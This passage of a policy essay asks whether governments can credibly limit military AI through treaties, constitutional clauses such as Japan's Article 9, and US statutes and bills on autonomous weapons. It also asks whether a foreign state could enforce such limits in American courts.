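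B also needs the notice before A grows much stronger. In the earlier example, for waiting to be worthwhile, B needed about a 72 per cent chance that the promise would hold. Suppose A has to announce its exit while its chance of winning a war is 0.6 rather than 0.8. B could then fight, which is worth 3, or accept a share worth the same. If the promise fails, waiting is therefore worth 3.2 to B instead of 1.4, so a 44 per cent chance that the promise will hold is enough.

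A cap on development could give this kind of early warning, because A could not build the most powerful systems until it had left. A promise that limits only how A uses AI would not, because A could become much stronger while keeping it and give notice only when ready to attack. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of China's, and four months' notice would not give China time to catch up. Early notice could also be dangerous, because a rival might treat the announcement as its last chance to attack on tolerable terms.

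Giving each country something it can use if the other leaves could reduce the danger. Finke mentions proposals for each government to hold a key to the other's AI infrastructure, which it could withhold to halt the other's AI development. Like Iran's stored centrifuges, the keys would be useful even if the other side broke its word. But each government would have to trust the devices, and the leading state would have to let its rival switch off some of its most valuable computers.

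Another option is to leave out the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke would omit the clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI, citing the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. But any member could end that treaty after a fixed period with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in 1934. American presidents have also acted alone to withdraw from treaties with no exit clause.

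A country can also break a treaty without leaving it. The Biological Weapons Convention allows withdrawal on three months' notice, but no member has ever withdrawn. The Soviet Union remained a member while running a large secret biological weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

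## Constitutional limits and their reinterpretation: Japan's Article 9

A government can also escape a limit by reinterpreting it without changing its text. Japan has done this publicly for more than seventy years, under a constitution that appears to forbid any armed forces.

In Article 9 of Japan's constitution, the Japanese people renounce war and the threat or use of force as a means of settling international disputes (Japanese Law Translation, *The Constitution of Japan*, 1946). The article's second paragraph commits Japan never to maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of each house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and then of a majority of voters in a referendum. The text of the constitution has not changed since it took effect in May 1947.

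Few domestic limits on military power are as explicit or as hard to repeal as Article 9, yet Japan now has destroyers, fighter aircraft and a programme to acquire long-range missiles. If Article 9 failed, vaguer clauses that are easier to amend are unlikely to do better.

### A gap in the text

American officers drafted Article 9 in February 1946, during the occupation. General Douglas MacArthur's notes had Japan renouncing war "even for preserving its own security". Charles Kades, who led the drafting, cut those words because he thought it unrealistic to deny a country the right to defend itself. But he did not state that right in the clause. Haley (2005) reports in *Waging War* that Kades feared the reaction in the United States, since Japan had called its own invasions self-defence. The text therefore left open whether Japan had a right to defend itself.

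The Japanese government at first interpreted Article 9 strictly. In June 1946 Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida told the Diet that the ban on armed forces ruled out even a war of self-defence. He said that admitting an exception would be harmful because "most wars have been fought in the cause of self-defense". Later governments abandoned this view (Law Library of Congress, *Japan*, 2015).

### From police reserve to Self-Defense Forces

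North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and American troops left Japan to fight there. In July MacArthur directed Yoshida to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. The United States, whose occupation officials had drafted Article 9, was thus the first to press for a way around its ban, three years after it took effect. Yoshida assured the Diet that the reserve was not military. In 1954, when an aid agreement with the United States obliged Japan to strengthen its defences, the Diet turned the reserve's successor into the Self-Defense Forces (SDF).

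In December 1954 the Cabinet said that Japan had renounced war but not the right to defend itself. It later defined "war potential" as forces much greater than the minimum needed for self-defence, so the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) were, by definition, not war potential. The government also accepted that it could use force only if Japan itself faced invasion, no other means would do, and the force was the minimum necessary. The upper house passed a resolution against sending the SDF abroad. The Ministry of Defense still held in *Defense of Japan 2012* that the constitution did not permit Japan to send troops into another country's territory to use force.

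### Why the courts stayed out

In 1957 demonstrators entered the American air base at Tachikawa, near Tokyo, to protest a runway extension. Judge Akio Date acquitted them in March 1959, reasoning that the American troops were war potential forbidden by Article 9. Prosecutors appealed directly to the Supreme Court of Japan, where all fifteen justices voted to overturn his ruling in *Judgment upon case of the so-called "SUNAKAWA CASE"* (1959).

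The court held that Japan had kept its right of self-defence and that foreign troops were not Japan's war potential, since Japan did not command them. It said that because the security treaty with the United States was highly political, judges should leave the question of its constitutionality to the Cabinet, the Diet and ultimately the voters unless the treaty was "obviously unconstitutional". The court did not decide whether the second paragraph of Article 9 bans Japan from keeping its own forces for self-defence.

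The United States had an interest in the result and, unlike a rival worried about Japanese rearmament, had access to the people deciding it. According to telegrams described by The Japan Times, Ambassador Douglas MacArthur II, the general's nephew, urged the foreign minister to take the case straight to the Supreme Court, and the chief justice then told the ambassador privately that it would have priority.

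Haley counts about 25 cases between 1951 and 2001 that challenged either the American bases or the SDF. Only one court found the SDF unconstitutional. In 1973 a district judge ruled for residents of Naganuma, a village in Hokkaido, who had sued over a missile site planned for a protected forest. A higher court reversed him, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held that the villagers no longer had standing because the government had taken steps to protect their water supply. In another case, two brothers had cut telephone lines at an SDF training ground. The court acquitted them because the lines were not defence equipment, so it did not have to decide whether the SDF was lawful. In 1952 the Supreme Court had refused to judge the police reserve without a concrete dispute.

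### The Cabinet Legislation Bureau

Because the Supreme Court would not say what Article 9 allowed, that task fell to the government's own lawyers in the Cabinet Legislation Bureau. The Bureau checks every bill before it goes to the Cabinet and advises ministers on the constitution. Haley argues that the court's silence gave the Bureau unparalleled influence over defence policy, and that the Bureau's opinions placed lasting restraints on successive governments.

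In October 1972 the government concluded that the constitution did not allow collective self-defence, although international law gives every state the right to it. Collective self-defence means using force to help another country that is under attack. The government reasoned that Japan could use force only when a foreign attack threatened to overturn its own people's right to life and liberty, and then only to the minimum extent necessary. In 1994 politicians pressed the Bureau to change this view. It replied that a government that wanted a policy requiring the opposite reading should amend the constitution.

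The Bureau could resist because of its reputation and its staffing. Its counsellors came from the ministries and stayed for about five years, and its director general rose from a small group of managers who had already served there. Until 2005 the Supreme Court had never struck down any part of a bill the Bureau had examined. But the Bureau worked for the Cabinet, which appointed its head, and its opinions were only advisory.

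Prime Minister Shinzo Abe wanted to amend the constitution but did not have the votes. In August 2013 he appointed Ichiro Komatsu director general of the Bureau. Komatsu was a diplomat who had never worked there and who favoured lifting the ban on collective self-defence. He fell ill and left in May 2014, and a career Bureau official succeeded him. Japanese newspapers later reported that the Bureau had received the final text of the new interpretation on 30 June and replied by telephone the next day that it had no opinion.

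### The decision of July 2014

The Japanese Cabinet's *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation* (2014) kept the government's 1972 reasoning but reversed its conclusion. The government had always accepted that Japan could use force if an attack threatened its people's survival. Ministers now argued that this principle had not changed, but that shifts in power, new weapons and "the rapid progress of technological innovation" meant an attack on another country could threaten Japan's survival too.

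| Condition for using force | Before July 2014 | Since July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened | Japan faces a present and wrongful danger of invasion | Someone has attacked Japan, or has attacked a country close to Japan in a way that threatens Japan's survival and clearly endangers its people's basic rights |
| Alternatives | No other appropriate means exist | No other appropriate means exist |
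| Amount of force | The minimum necessary | The minimum necessary |

Critics replied that the 1972 document had used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. One essay, published by Asia Research News, was titled *Cabinet Decision Fails as an Interpretation, Gets a Score of 0*. In June 2015 three constitutional scholars testified to a Diet commission about the bills to put the decision into law. All three, including the one the governing party had invited, called the bills unconstitutional. The Diet passed them that September after more than 200 hours of debate.

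In December 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's Cabinet decided to acquire missiles that could hit launch sites in another country, which it called a counterstrike capability. This required no new interpretation of Article 9, because governments had said since 1956 that such a strike could be constitutional if nothing else would stop an attack. They had chosen not to buy weapons for it.

Japan also loosened its rules on arms exports. Article 9 does not mention exports, but Cabinets restricted them in its spirit from 1967 and almost banned them in 1976. Abe's Cabinet replaced these restrictions with looser rules in 2014. Kishida's Cabinet allowed transfers of Patriot missiles to the United States in 2023, and in 2024 it allowed exports to third countries of a fighter that Japan is developing with Britain and Italy.

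### Taiwan and the push to amend

In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Diet that a Chinese attack on Taiwan involving warships could be a "survival-threatening situation", the legal term for an attack on another country that would allow Japan to use force. China demanded that she retract the remark and advised its citizens not to travel to Japan. Three days after her remark, Takaichi said that the government would judge each case on all the available information. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeats this in *Japan's Security Policy* (2026) and calls the government's position consistent. In principle, the Diet must approve the use of force beforehand, but the government first decides whether a situation qualifies, and China cannot know in advance how it will decide.

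Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won 316 of the 465 lower-house seats in February 2026, more than two-thirds, but the governing coalition has no majority in the upper house. Japan Today's *Takaichi to push constitutional reform with new supermajority in Diet* cites a political scientist who thinks supporters of amendment could reach two-thirds there in 2028. The governing parties also disagree about what to change, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). The LDP would keep the text and add a mention of the SDF. Its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, would delete the second paragraph and establish a national defence force. Takaichi wants a proposal in sight by the LDP's convention in February 2027.

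Voters are less eager than the LDP to amend Article 9. A 2025 poll reported by The Asia Business Daily found that 80 per cent of respondents saw no need to change Article 9's first paragraph, while 47 per cent would revise the second and 49 per cent would not. Sakaiya (2026) notes in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* that most voters support the military build-up but differ from the LDP on whether it requires an amendment. Reinterpretation may help explain their reluctance, because voters who already have the defence policy they want have little reason to change the text.

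### Did the clause fail?

One can easily argue that Article 9 failed to bind the government. The law professor Junji An'nen, who supports the government's interpretation on practical grounds, concedes that an innocent reader of the article would conclude that Japan could have no forces of any kind. The courts deferred to the politicians. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau said in 1994 that allowing collective self-defence would need an amendment, but twenty years later it gave way to a Cabinet that had picked its director. The referendum requirement protected the article's wording but gave voters no direct say in its interpretation.

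Article 9 arguably still restrained Japan, because each change took a long time. Japan waited sixty years after creating the SDF before it claimed any right to defend another country. In the 1991 Gulf War it sent about $13 billion instead of combat troops, and in 2004 it sent ground troops to Iraq for reconstruction. The SDF has not killed anyone in combat. Adam Liff, in *Policy by Other Means* (2017), places the 2014 decision in a long line of politically motivated reinterpretations and stresses the strict conditions attached to it.

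Those conditions came partly from Komeito, a coalition partner with pacifist roots. Abe's advisory panel had asked for a right of collective self-defence and for participation in collective security, according to a document in "The World and Japan" Database (2014), an archive of diplomatic texts. But Abe needed Komeito's support, and the Cabinet adopted something narrower. In *Pacifist principles preserved* (2014), Komeito claimed that the decision had kept and clarified the limits of Article 9. It had an interest in saying so, but the Japan Innovation Party evidently agrees that real limits remain, since it wants an amendment to remove them. That party replaced Komeito in the coalition in October 2025, so the party that narrowed the 2014 decision no longer has a veto.

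It is harder to say how much of the delay Article 9 itself caused. The near-ban on arms exports rested only on Cabinet policy, yet it lasted from 1976 to 2014, with some exceptions. The view that the constitution barred collective self-defence lasted only four years longer, from 1972 to 2014. Both may have depended largely on a public that disliked military adventures and a government that gained from restraint. An'nen points out that Article 9 helped Japan resist American demands, much as a fixed statute strengthens a negotiator in Schelling's account. Japan also had American protection, so it seldom needed the powers it had given up. When it did feel exposed, in 1950, it began to rearm within weeks, despite the plainest part of the ban. A promise of AI restraint would likewise be hardest to keep when a government thought its country was in danger.

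### What the neighbours relied on

The evidence suggests that the American alliance did more than Article 9 itself to reassure China and South Korea. Thomas Christensen's *China, the U.S.-Japan Alliance, and the Security Dilemma in East Asia* (1999) drew on interviews with Chinese analysts, who generally trusted Japan less than the United States. Many valued the alliance as a "bottle cap" that kept Japan from rearming on its own, though they worried that it might come to protect Japanese power while it grew. Henry Kissinger had similarly argued to Zhou Enlai, China's premier, in 1971 that Japan would be more dangerous without its American ally.

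*The Logic of Reassurance and Japan's Grand Strategy* (Paul Midford, 2002) gives more weight to Japan's own conduct, arguing that Japan kept its military role small partly so that neighbours who remembered its aggression would not combine against it. In later work on public opinion, Midford found that the Japanese accept force to defend their territory but doubt its usefulness abroad. On this account, a pattern of behaviour with public support reassured foreigners, and Article 9 was one expression of that pattern.

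The governments' reactions are harder to interpret. In 2014 China accused Abe of exaggerating a Chinese threat, and South Korea said that Japan could not exercise collective self-defence in matters affecting the Korean peninsula without Seoul's request or consent. Seoul's demand for its own veto suggests it did not expect Japanese law to protect it. Chinese state media now cover the amendment debate closely. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026) quotes opposition lawmakers and reports a rally of about 14,000 people outside the Diet. But China has reason to object to any Japanese build-up, whether or not it ever relied on the clause, and loses little by doing so.

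If Japan's alliance with the United States reassured China more than Article 9 did, the example is discouraging for a state leading in AI. China could tolerate a stronger Japan partly because the United States, a more powerful ally, could restrain Japan, but the United States has no more powerful ally to restrain it.

### Writing a limit on military AI

A constitutional ban on "offensive AI", or on military systems "beyond what defence requires", would need as much interpretation as "war potential" did in Article 9. Any standard tied to defence changes with the threat. Suppose state A may build only as many AI attack systems as it needs to match state B, and B always builds a tenth more than A. Each round raises A's ceiling by a tenth, so after seven rounds the ceiling has nearly doubled, although no official has reinterpreted the ban.

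New technology also gives officials a reason to reinterpret constitutional limits, as it did in Japan in 2014. A government could argue that its promise never to use AI to disable a rival's defences was based on a slower kind of war, and that striking first had become the minimum necessary for survival. Japan took decades to move from a police reserve to collective self-defence, but a government with a growing lead in AI might want to make a comparable change within a year.

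Narrower terms would help, because officials would find it harder to reinterpret a rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch than a ban on "offensive" systems. Narrow rules become outdated sooner, though, and may not cover weapons that the drafters did not imagine. The clause could also specify who interprets it. Japan's experience suggests giving that role to someone the executive cannot replace, guaranteeing someone the right to sue, and requiring the same majorities for a new reading as for an amendment. Each of these safeguards would also make the limit harder to loosen when loosening was justified, so a government that expected emergencies would probably resist them.

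Abe's Cabinet published its new interpretation of Article 9, and the Diet debated the laws that followed for months before they took effect in March 2016. China and South Korea could read the new conditions and adjust. A government could instead change the meaning of a limit on AI weapons in a classified legal opinion, as American administrations have done with other limits, and other states would go on relying on the old meaning.

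## Statutory limits on military AI

A statute can be more detailed than a constitutional clause, and legislators can amend it as weapons change. The added detail might avoid the vagueness that let Japanese governments reinterpret Article 9. But a statute can sound strict while forbidding very little, so a rival would want to know six things about it.

1. Whom does it bind? A law addressed to the defence department may leave out the intelligence agencies.
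2. How does it define its key terms?
3. Who can waive it, and on what grounds?
4. Whom must officials tell when they use a waiver or an exception?
5. What happens to an official who breaks it?
6. When does it expire?

The answers matter only if the law covers the attack the rival fears. That attack might be the earlier example of a president ordering an AI cyberattack that shuts down the rival's air defences, or a strike in which AI locates the rival's hidden nuclear missiles and a president orders their destruction. A human makes the decision in both cases. Most American rules on military AI concern human control over weapons, so they reassure a rival about accidents but not about what the humans intend.

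### The rules in force

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

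Congress has added two provisions through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. The act for fiscal 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, senior Pentagon officials will use it to make policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and on reducing its risks.

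| | Directive 3000.09 | Nuclear policy, fiscal 2025 | Steering committee, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The Defense Department | Nobody in particular | The Pentagon officials who sit on it |
| Key term | Human judgment, without a definition of the "appropriate" level | Human action, without a definition | Advanced AI |
| Waiver | The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, for urgent military need | None needed, since it forbids nothing | None needed, since it forbids nothing |
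| Whom officials must tell | The congressional defence committees, within 30 days of changing the directive | Nobody | Congress, in a report due in January 2027 |
| Penalty | Internal discipline at most | None | None |
| Expiry | None, but the department can rewrite it | None | End of 2027 |

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. In its letter to the two armed services committees, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), ARI also objects that the phrase about human judgment is undefined. Defining it would not reassure a rival that feared the cyberattack, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities. The steering committee is the only one of the three that deals directly with AI powerful enough to cause a large power shift, and its job is to study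 the subject and recommend policy.

### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed turning much of the directive into law in its draft NDAA for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon would have to ensure appropriate levels of human judgment, and its weapons would need a way for operators to intervene and a record of how they selected targets. The draft would also ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". At the same time, it urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

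Republicans hold the majority on the committee, but its language largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The committee changed some of the wording, but the bill as introduced shows in detail how such limits would work.

The Coons-Reed bill tries to define appropriate human judgment by sorting weapons into two levels. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose moderate to high risk. The bill does not specify how much judgment a person must exercise at either level, so the Pentagon would still decide that.

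The bill exempts ten categories of system from its general policy and review requirements. One category is cyber capabilities "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature", which would probably include the attack on air defences, since shutting down a radar need not kill anyone. The bill's outright prohibitions still apply to exempt systems, but they cover only nuclear launch decisions, surveillance of people in the United States, and lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

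The last exemption covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The defence secretary could use one after finding it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, unless one of the four congressional defence committees objected within 30 days. A president could treat such an objection as advisory, so the committees may not be extra veto players. In INS v. Chadha (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a new law, and presidents have since treated many clauses of this kind as advisory.

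Military lawyers must update their legal review of a weapon before the military fields it. The bill would also let the under secretary for research and engineering waive this requirement for more than a year "in response to real-world conflict or for compelling national interest". The directive's waiver does not cover legal reviews, so in this respect the statute could be looser than the policy it replaces.

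Even the prohibitions apply "except as may be provided in another statute". A later law could override them even without this phrase, but the phrase makes it easier for a president to claim permission under a law that never mentions AI. In Hamdi v. Rumsfeld (2004), four justices found that Congress's 2001 authorisation to use force satisfied an older law against detaining citizens "except pursuant to an Act of Congress". If Congress authorised a war with a rival, a president could similarly argue that it had also authorised the prohibited methods.

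The bill sets no penalty for a breach and creates no right to sue, so the defence committees would have to enforce its limits through hearings and their control of funding. The Pentagon would report to them every year until January 2037, but they may find it harder to learn what is happening. In November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their government work, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. Contractors that don't comply could lose their contracts.

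The limits might also weaken as AI improves. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo about the bill, which would require human oversight and manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". That makes sense for preventing accidents, since a reliable weapon needs less supervision. But a rival has more to fear from American weapons that work, so the limits would end as the threat to the rival increased.

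### The rival bills

Several other bills would have set different limits. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would ban using AI for nuclear targeting as well as launch. The committee's text omits the targeting ban, so AI could find a rival's missile submarines, choose which to destroy and recommend when to strike, provided that a person gave the order. Gillibrand's bill would prohibit using AI this way for a nuclear strike, though apparently not to find the same submarines for conventional weapons.

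Senator Mark Kelly's bill, *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), concerned human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons, and the committee adopted substantial parts of it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces the quoted phrase to Kelly. Commanders would have to exercise such responsibility over lethal force, according to *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can be answerable for an attack without having chosen the target.

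In July two Democrats and a Republican introduced the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. The word "or" lets the Pentagon choose the least demanding of the three. The bill would also make commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, a much more precise rule. An inspector could tell from the records whether a commander had done so. Missile defence would be exempt, and the checking rule would lapse after five years, which could be about when a rival most needed it.

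### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July Democrats stopped the full Senate from debating it because they objected to the war with Iran and the level of defence spending. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. That version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon. It also requires updates to the department's policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

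Staff from the two chambers began reconciling the texts in September without waiting for a Senate vote. After Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, the committee leaders hoped to finish a compromise within weeks. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expected no floor vote before December and listed the main disputes as spending, Iran, acquisition rules, shipbuilding and the Pentagon's name. The AI limits were not listed, so they may have been relatively uncontroversial, but negotiators could still drop them. On 1 December lawmakers were still trying to add controls on chip exports to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

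The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats on 3 January. Reed would then be well placed to revive his text, since he is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Trump might veto a bill containing it, as he did the fiscal 2021 act, though Congress overrode that veto. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, well short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a veto if every member votes.

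Meanwhile the Pentagon is expanding the forces that the bill would regulate. On 3 December it published a memo setting out steps to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Pentagon wants Congress to give the command special powers but has begun planning without them.

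### Contracts, pledges and international talks

Private companies have also tried to limit military AI through contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred the Pentagon from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

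In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet. The Pentagon tried to pressure Anthropic into releasing it from the limits in their contract, then turned to another supplier. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement. The published wording barred using its systems to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon can therefore loosen this restriction by rewriting its own directive.

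The dispute helped produce a bill. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), a statement from Senator Coons's office, cites the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insisted on safeguards. A company's refusal may therefore have more effect by alerting legislators than by withholding its product.

The White House accord of September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, binds the companies even less. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes commitments on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Its commitments concern how the companies manage their own work and would not stop the armed forces from using what the companies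 build against a rival.

The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so a foreign government worried about French or German military AI would have to look for limits in French or German law.

International talks might have produced a limit that no legislature could repeal on its own. On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers, agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. The chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol, and nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules. But the members decide by consensus, and some countries rejected the word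 "negotiate", so the agreed text does not commit anyone to a treaty.

Before the meeting, the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments can update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would leave countries under different law depending on whether they ratified it. Both points are fair, but a later president could drop a non-binding political commitment as easily as Trump dropped the Iran deal.

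### Two nuclear weapons laws

Congress has limited American weapons by statute before, and two laws from the early 1990s suggest how long such limits last. In 1993 it banned research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb. Supporters feared that small warheads would make nuclear war easier to contemplate. The law precisely defined the weapons it covered and had no expiry date.

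The ban lasted ten years. President George W. Bush's administration said the ban discouraged useful research, and Congress repealed it in November 2003, about a year after Republicans won back the Senate. Congress still required its specific approval before engineers could begin developing such a weapon, but it loosened this requirement in 2018. By early 2020 the Navy had deployed a reduced-yield version of an existing submarine warhead, although outside estimates put its yield at or slightly above the old threshold. The ban's precise definition made it hard to evade, but Congress could still repeal it.

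The other law halted nuclear testing. In 1992 Congress attached a moratorium to a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush objected to the moratorium but signed the bill, partly because it also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas. The law stopped all tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 for safety and reliability. After September 1996 it banned testing unless another country tested.

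In May 1998 India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, which lifted the statutory ban on US nuclear tests. Russia and China had not tested since the ban took effect in 1996, yet they lost whatever protection it had given them. A law that suspended limits on military AI whenever any foreign state crossed a line would have the same weakness, and it would probably fail sooner, since many more countries can build an autonomous drone than a nuclear bomb.

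In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear test explosions, but the United States still conducted none for at least another 27 years. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered testing to resume, but his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The United States refrained partly because a worldwide halt preserved its lead. It had carried out more than 1,000 tests, more than any other country, and had built expensive laboratories that could check its warheads without exploding them. A promise not to use AI against rivals would instead require the leading state to leave its advantage unused.

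## Whether foreign states can enforce another country's law

Russia and China benefited from the American ban on nuclear testing, but Congress had promised them nothing, and neither could have sued if a president had broken the ban. A rival state would probably be in the same position under a law restricting military AI.

In the earlier example, a president orders an AI cyberattack on the air defences of a rival, B. Suppose Congress had forbidden the attack. B's radars fail, and B blames the president and sues the United States in a federal court in Washington.

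### When foreign governments can sue

B's case would not fail merely because B is a foreign government. In The Sapphire (1871) the Supreme Court accepted that the French emperor could sue over a ship collision in San Francisco harbour. In Pfizer v. Government of India (1978) it let India, Iran and the Philippines seek triple damages from drug companies they accused of fixing prices. Mexico lost its suit against American gun makers in 2025, but only because a statute shields the industry from most such claims.

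In those cases the foreign governments were suing private parties. Foreign governments can also challenge the American government over duties on their exports, because Congress has expressly let them take part in these trade cases and appeal to a specialised court. Congress could write the same right into a law on military AI, but it could also take the right away. Four years after the Pfizer ruling, it passed a law limiting most foreign governments to recovering the damages they had actually suffered.

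The Pfizer judgment also limited access to US courts to governments that the United States recognises and is at peace with, and left the executive to decide which governments qualify. If the attack on B's radars started a war, B might lose that access just when it needed it.

### Suing the United States over an attack

Sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent, is the most basic obstacle. Germany faced this obstacle in 1999, when it asked the US Supreme Court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona officials had not told him of his treaty right to contact a German consulate. The justices refused to intervene, noting that the United States did not appear to have waived its immunity, and Arizona executed him the same day.

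Congress has waived immunity for some claims, but the waivers are poorly suited to B's case. The main waiver for damages excludes injuries suffered abroad. Another lets people sue to stop unlawful official conduct, but it excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war.

B would also need standing. Courts generally require an injury that has happened or is about to happen, and beforehand B could show only that it feared an attack. After the attack the injury would be real, but a judge could not undo it. B would still have to show that Congress meant the law to protect interests like its own. The government would answer that Congress wanted to prevent accidental wars and keep Americans in charge of American weapons. B could reply that a ban on disabling foreign air defences protects whoever owns them. That reply would be stronger the more precisely the law described the forbidden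 attack.

Arguments about a law's purpose can also cause problems for domestic governments. In December 2025 three appeals judges let Trump keep National Guard troops in Washington while the city challenged the deployment. They found that the city had not identified "any ongoing injury to its statutory interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). Another panel heard the main appeal in October 2026.

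Even if B had standing, a court might dismiss its suit under the political question doctrine. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that President Clinton linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. Its owner denied the link and sued. In El-Shifa v. United States (2010) the appeals court in Washington dismissed his case, reasoning that judges may not decide whether a president was right to attack a foreign target. Judge Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but wrote separately that the doctrine should not apply when someone alleges that the president broke a statute. He now sits on the Supreme Court, so his view may be B's most promising argument.

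B would still have to prove who had attacked it. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security, and a judge may dismiss a case that cannot go on without it. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had seized by mistake and held in Afghanistan, lost his American case on this ground in 2007. Five years later the European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia, which had handed him over, to pay him €60,000. Proving the attack might also reveal how B detects intrusions, which it would want to keep secret.

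If B had an even chance of getting past each of immunity, standing, the political question doctrine and state secrets, and the results were independent, it would reach a trial about one time in sixteen.

B cannot rely on the Constitution to overcome these obstacles. Congress required groups that received American money for fighting HIV abroad to oppose prostitution explicitly. The Supreme Court struck down this condition for American groups in 2013, on free speech grounds. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2020), it upheld the condition for their foreign affiliates because foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. There are narrow exceptions, such as the right of detainees at Guantánamo Bay to challenge their detention. An appeals court has also held that a foreign state is not a "person" with a right to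 due process. B therefore has only the rights that Congress or a treaty gives it.

### A treaty and a World Court judgment

A treaty, unlike a domestic law, is a promise to another state, but American courts still might not enforce it. Mexico found that this can happen even after an international court has ruled on the treaty.

Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police must tell foreigners they arrest that they may contact their consulate. The United States had ratified the convention and accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) over disputes about it. In 2004, in a case Mexico brought, the ICJ found that American officials had not told 51 Mexicans, most of them on death row, of this right, and ruled that the United States must review their convictions and sentences.

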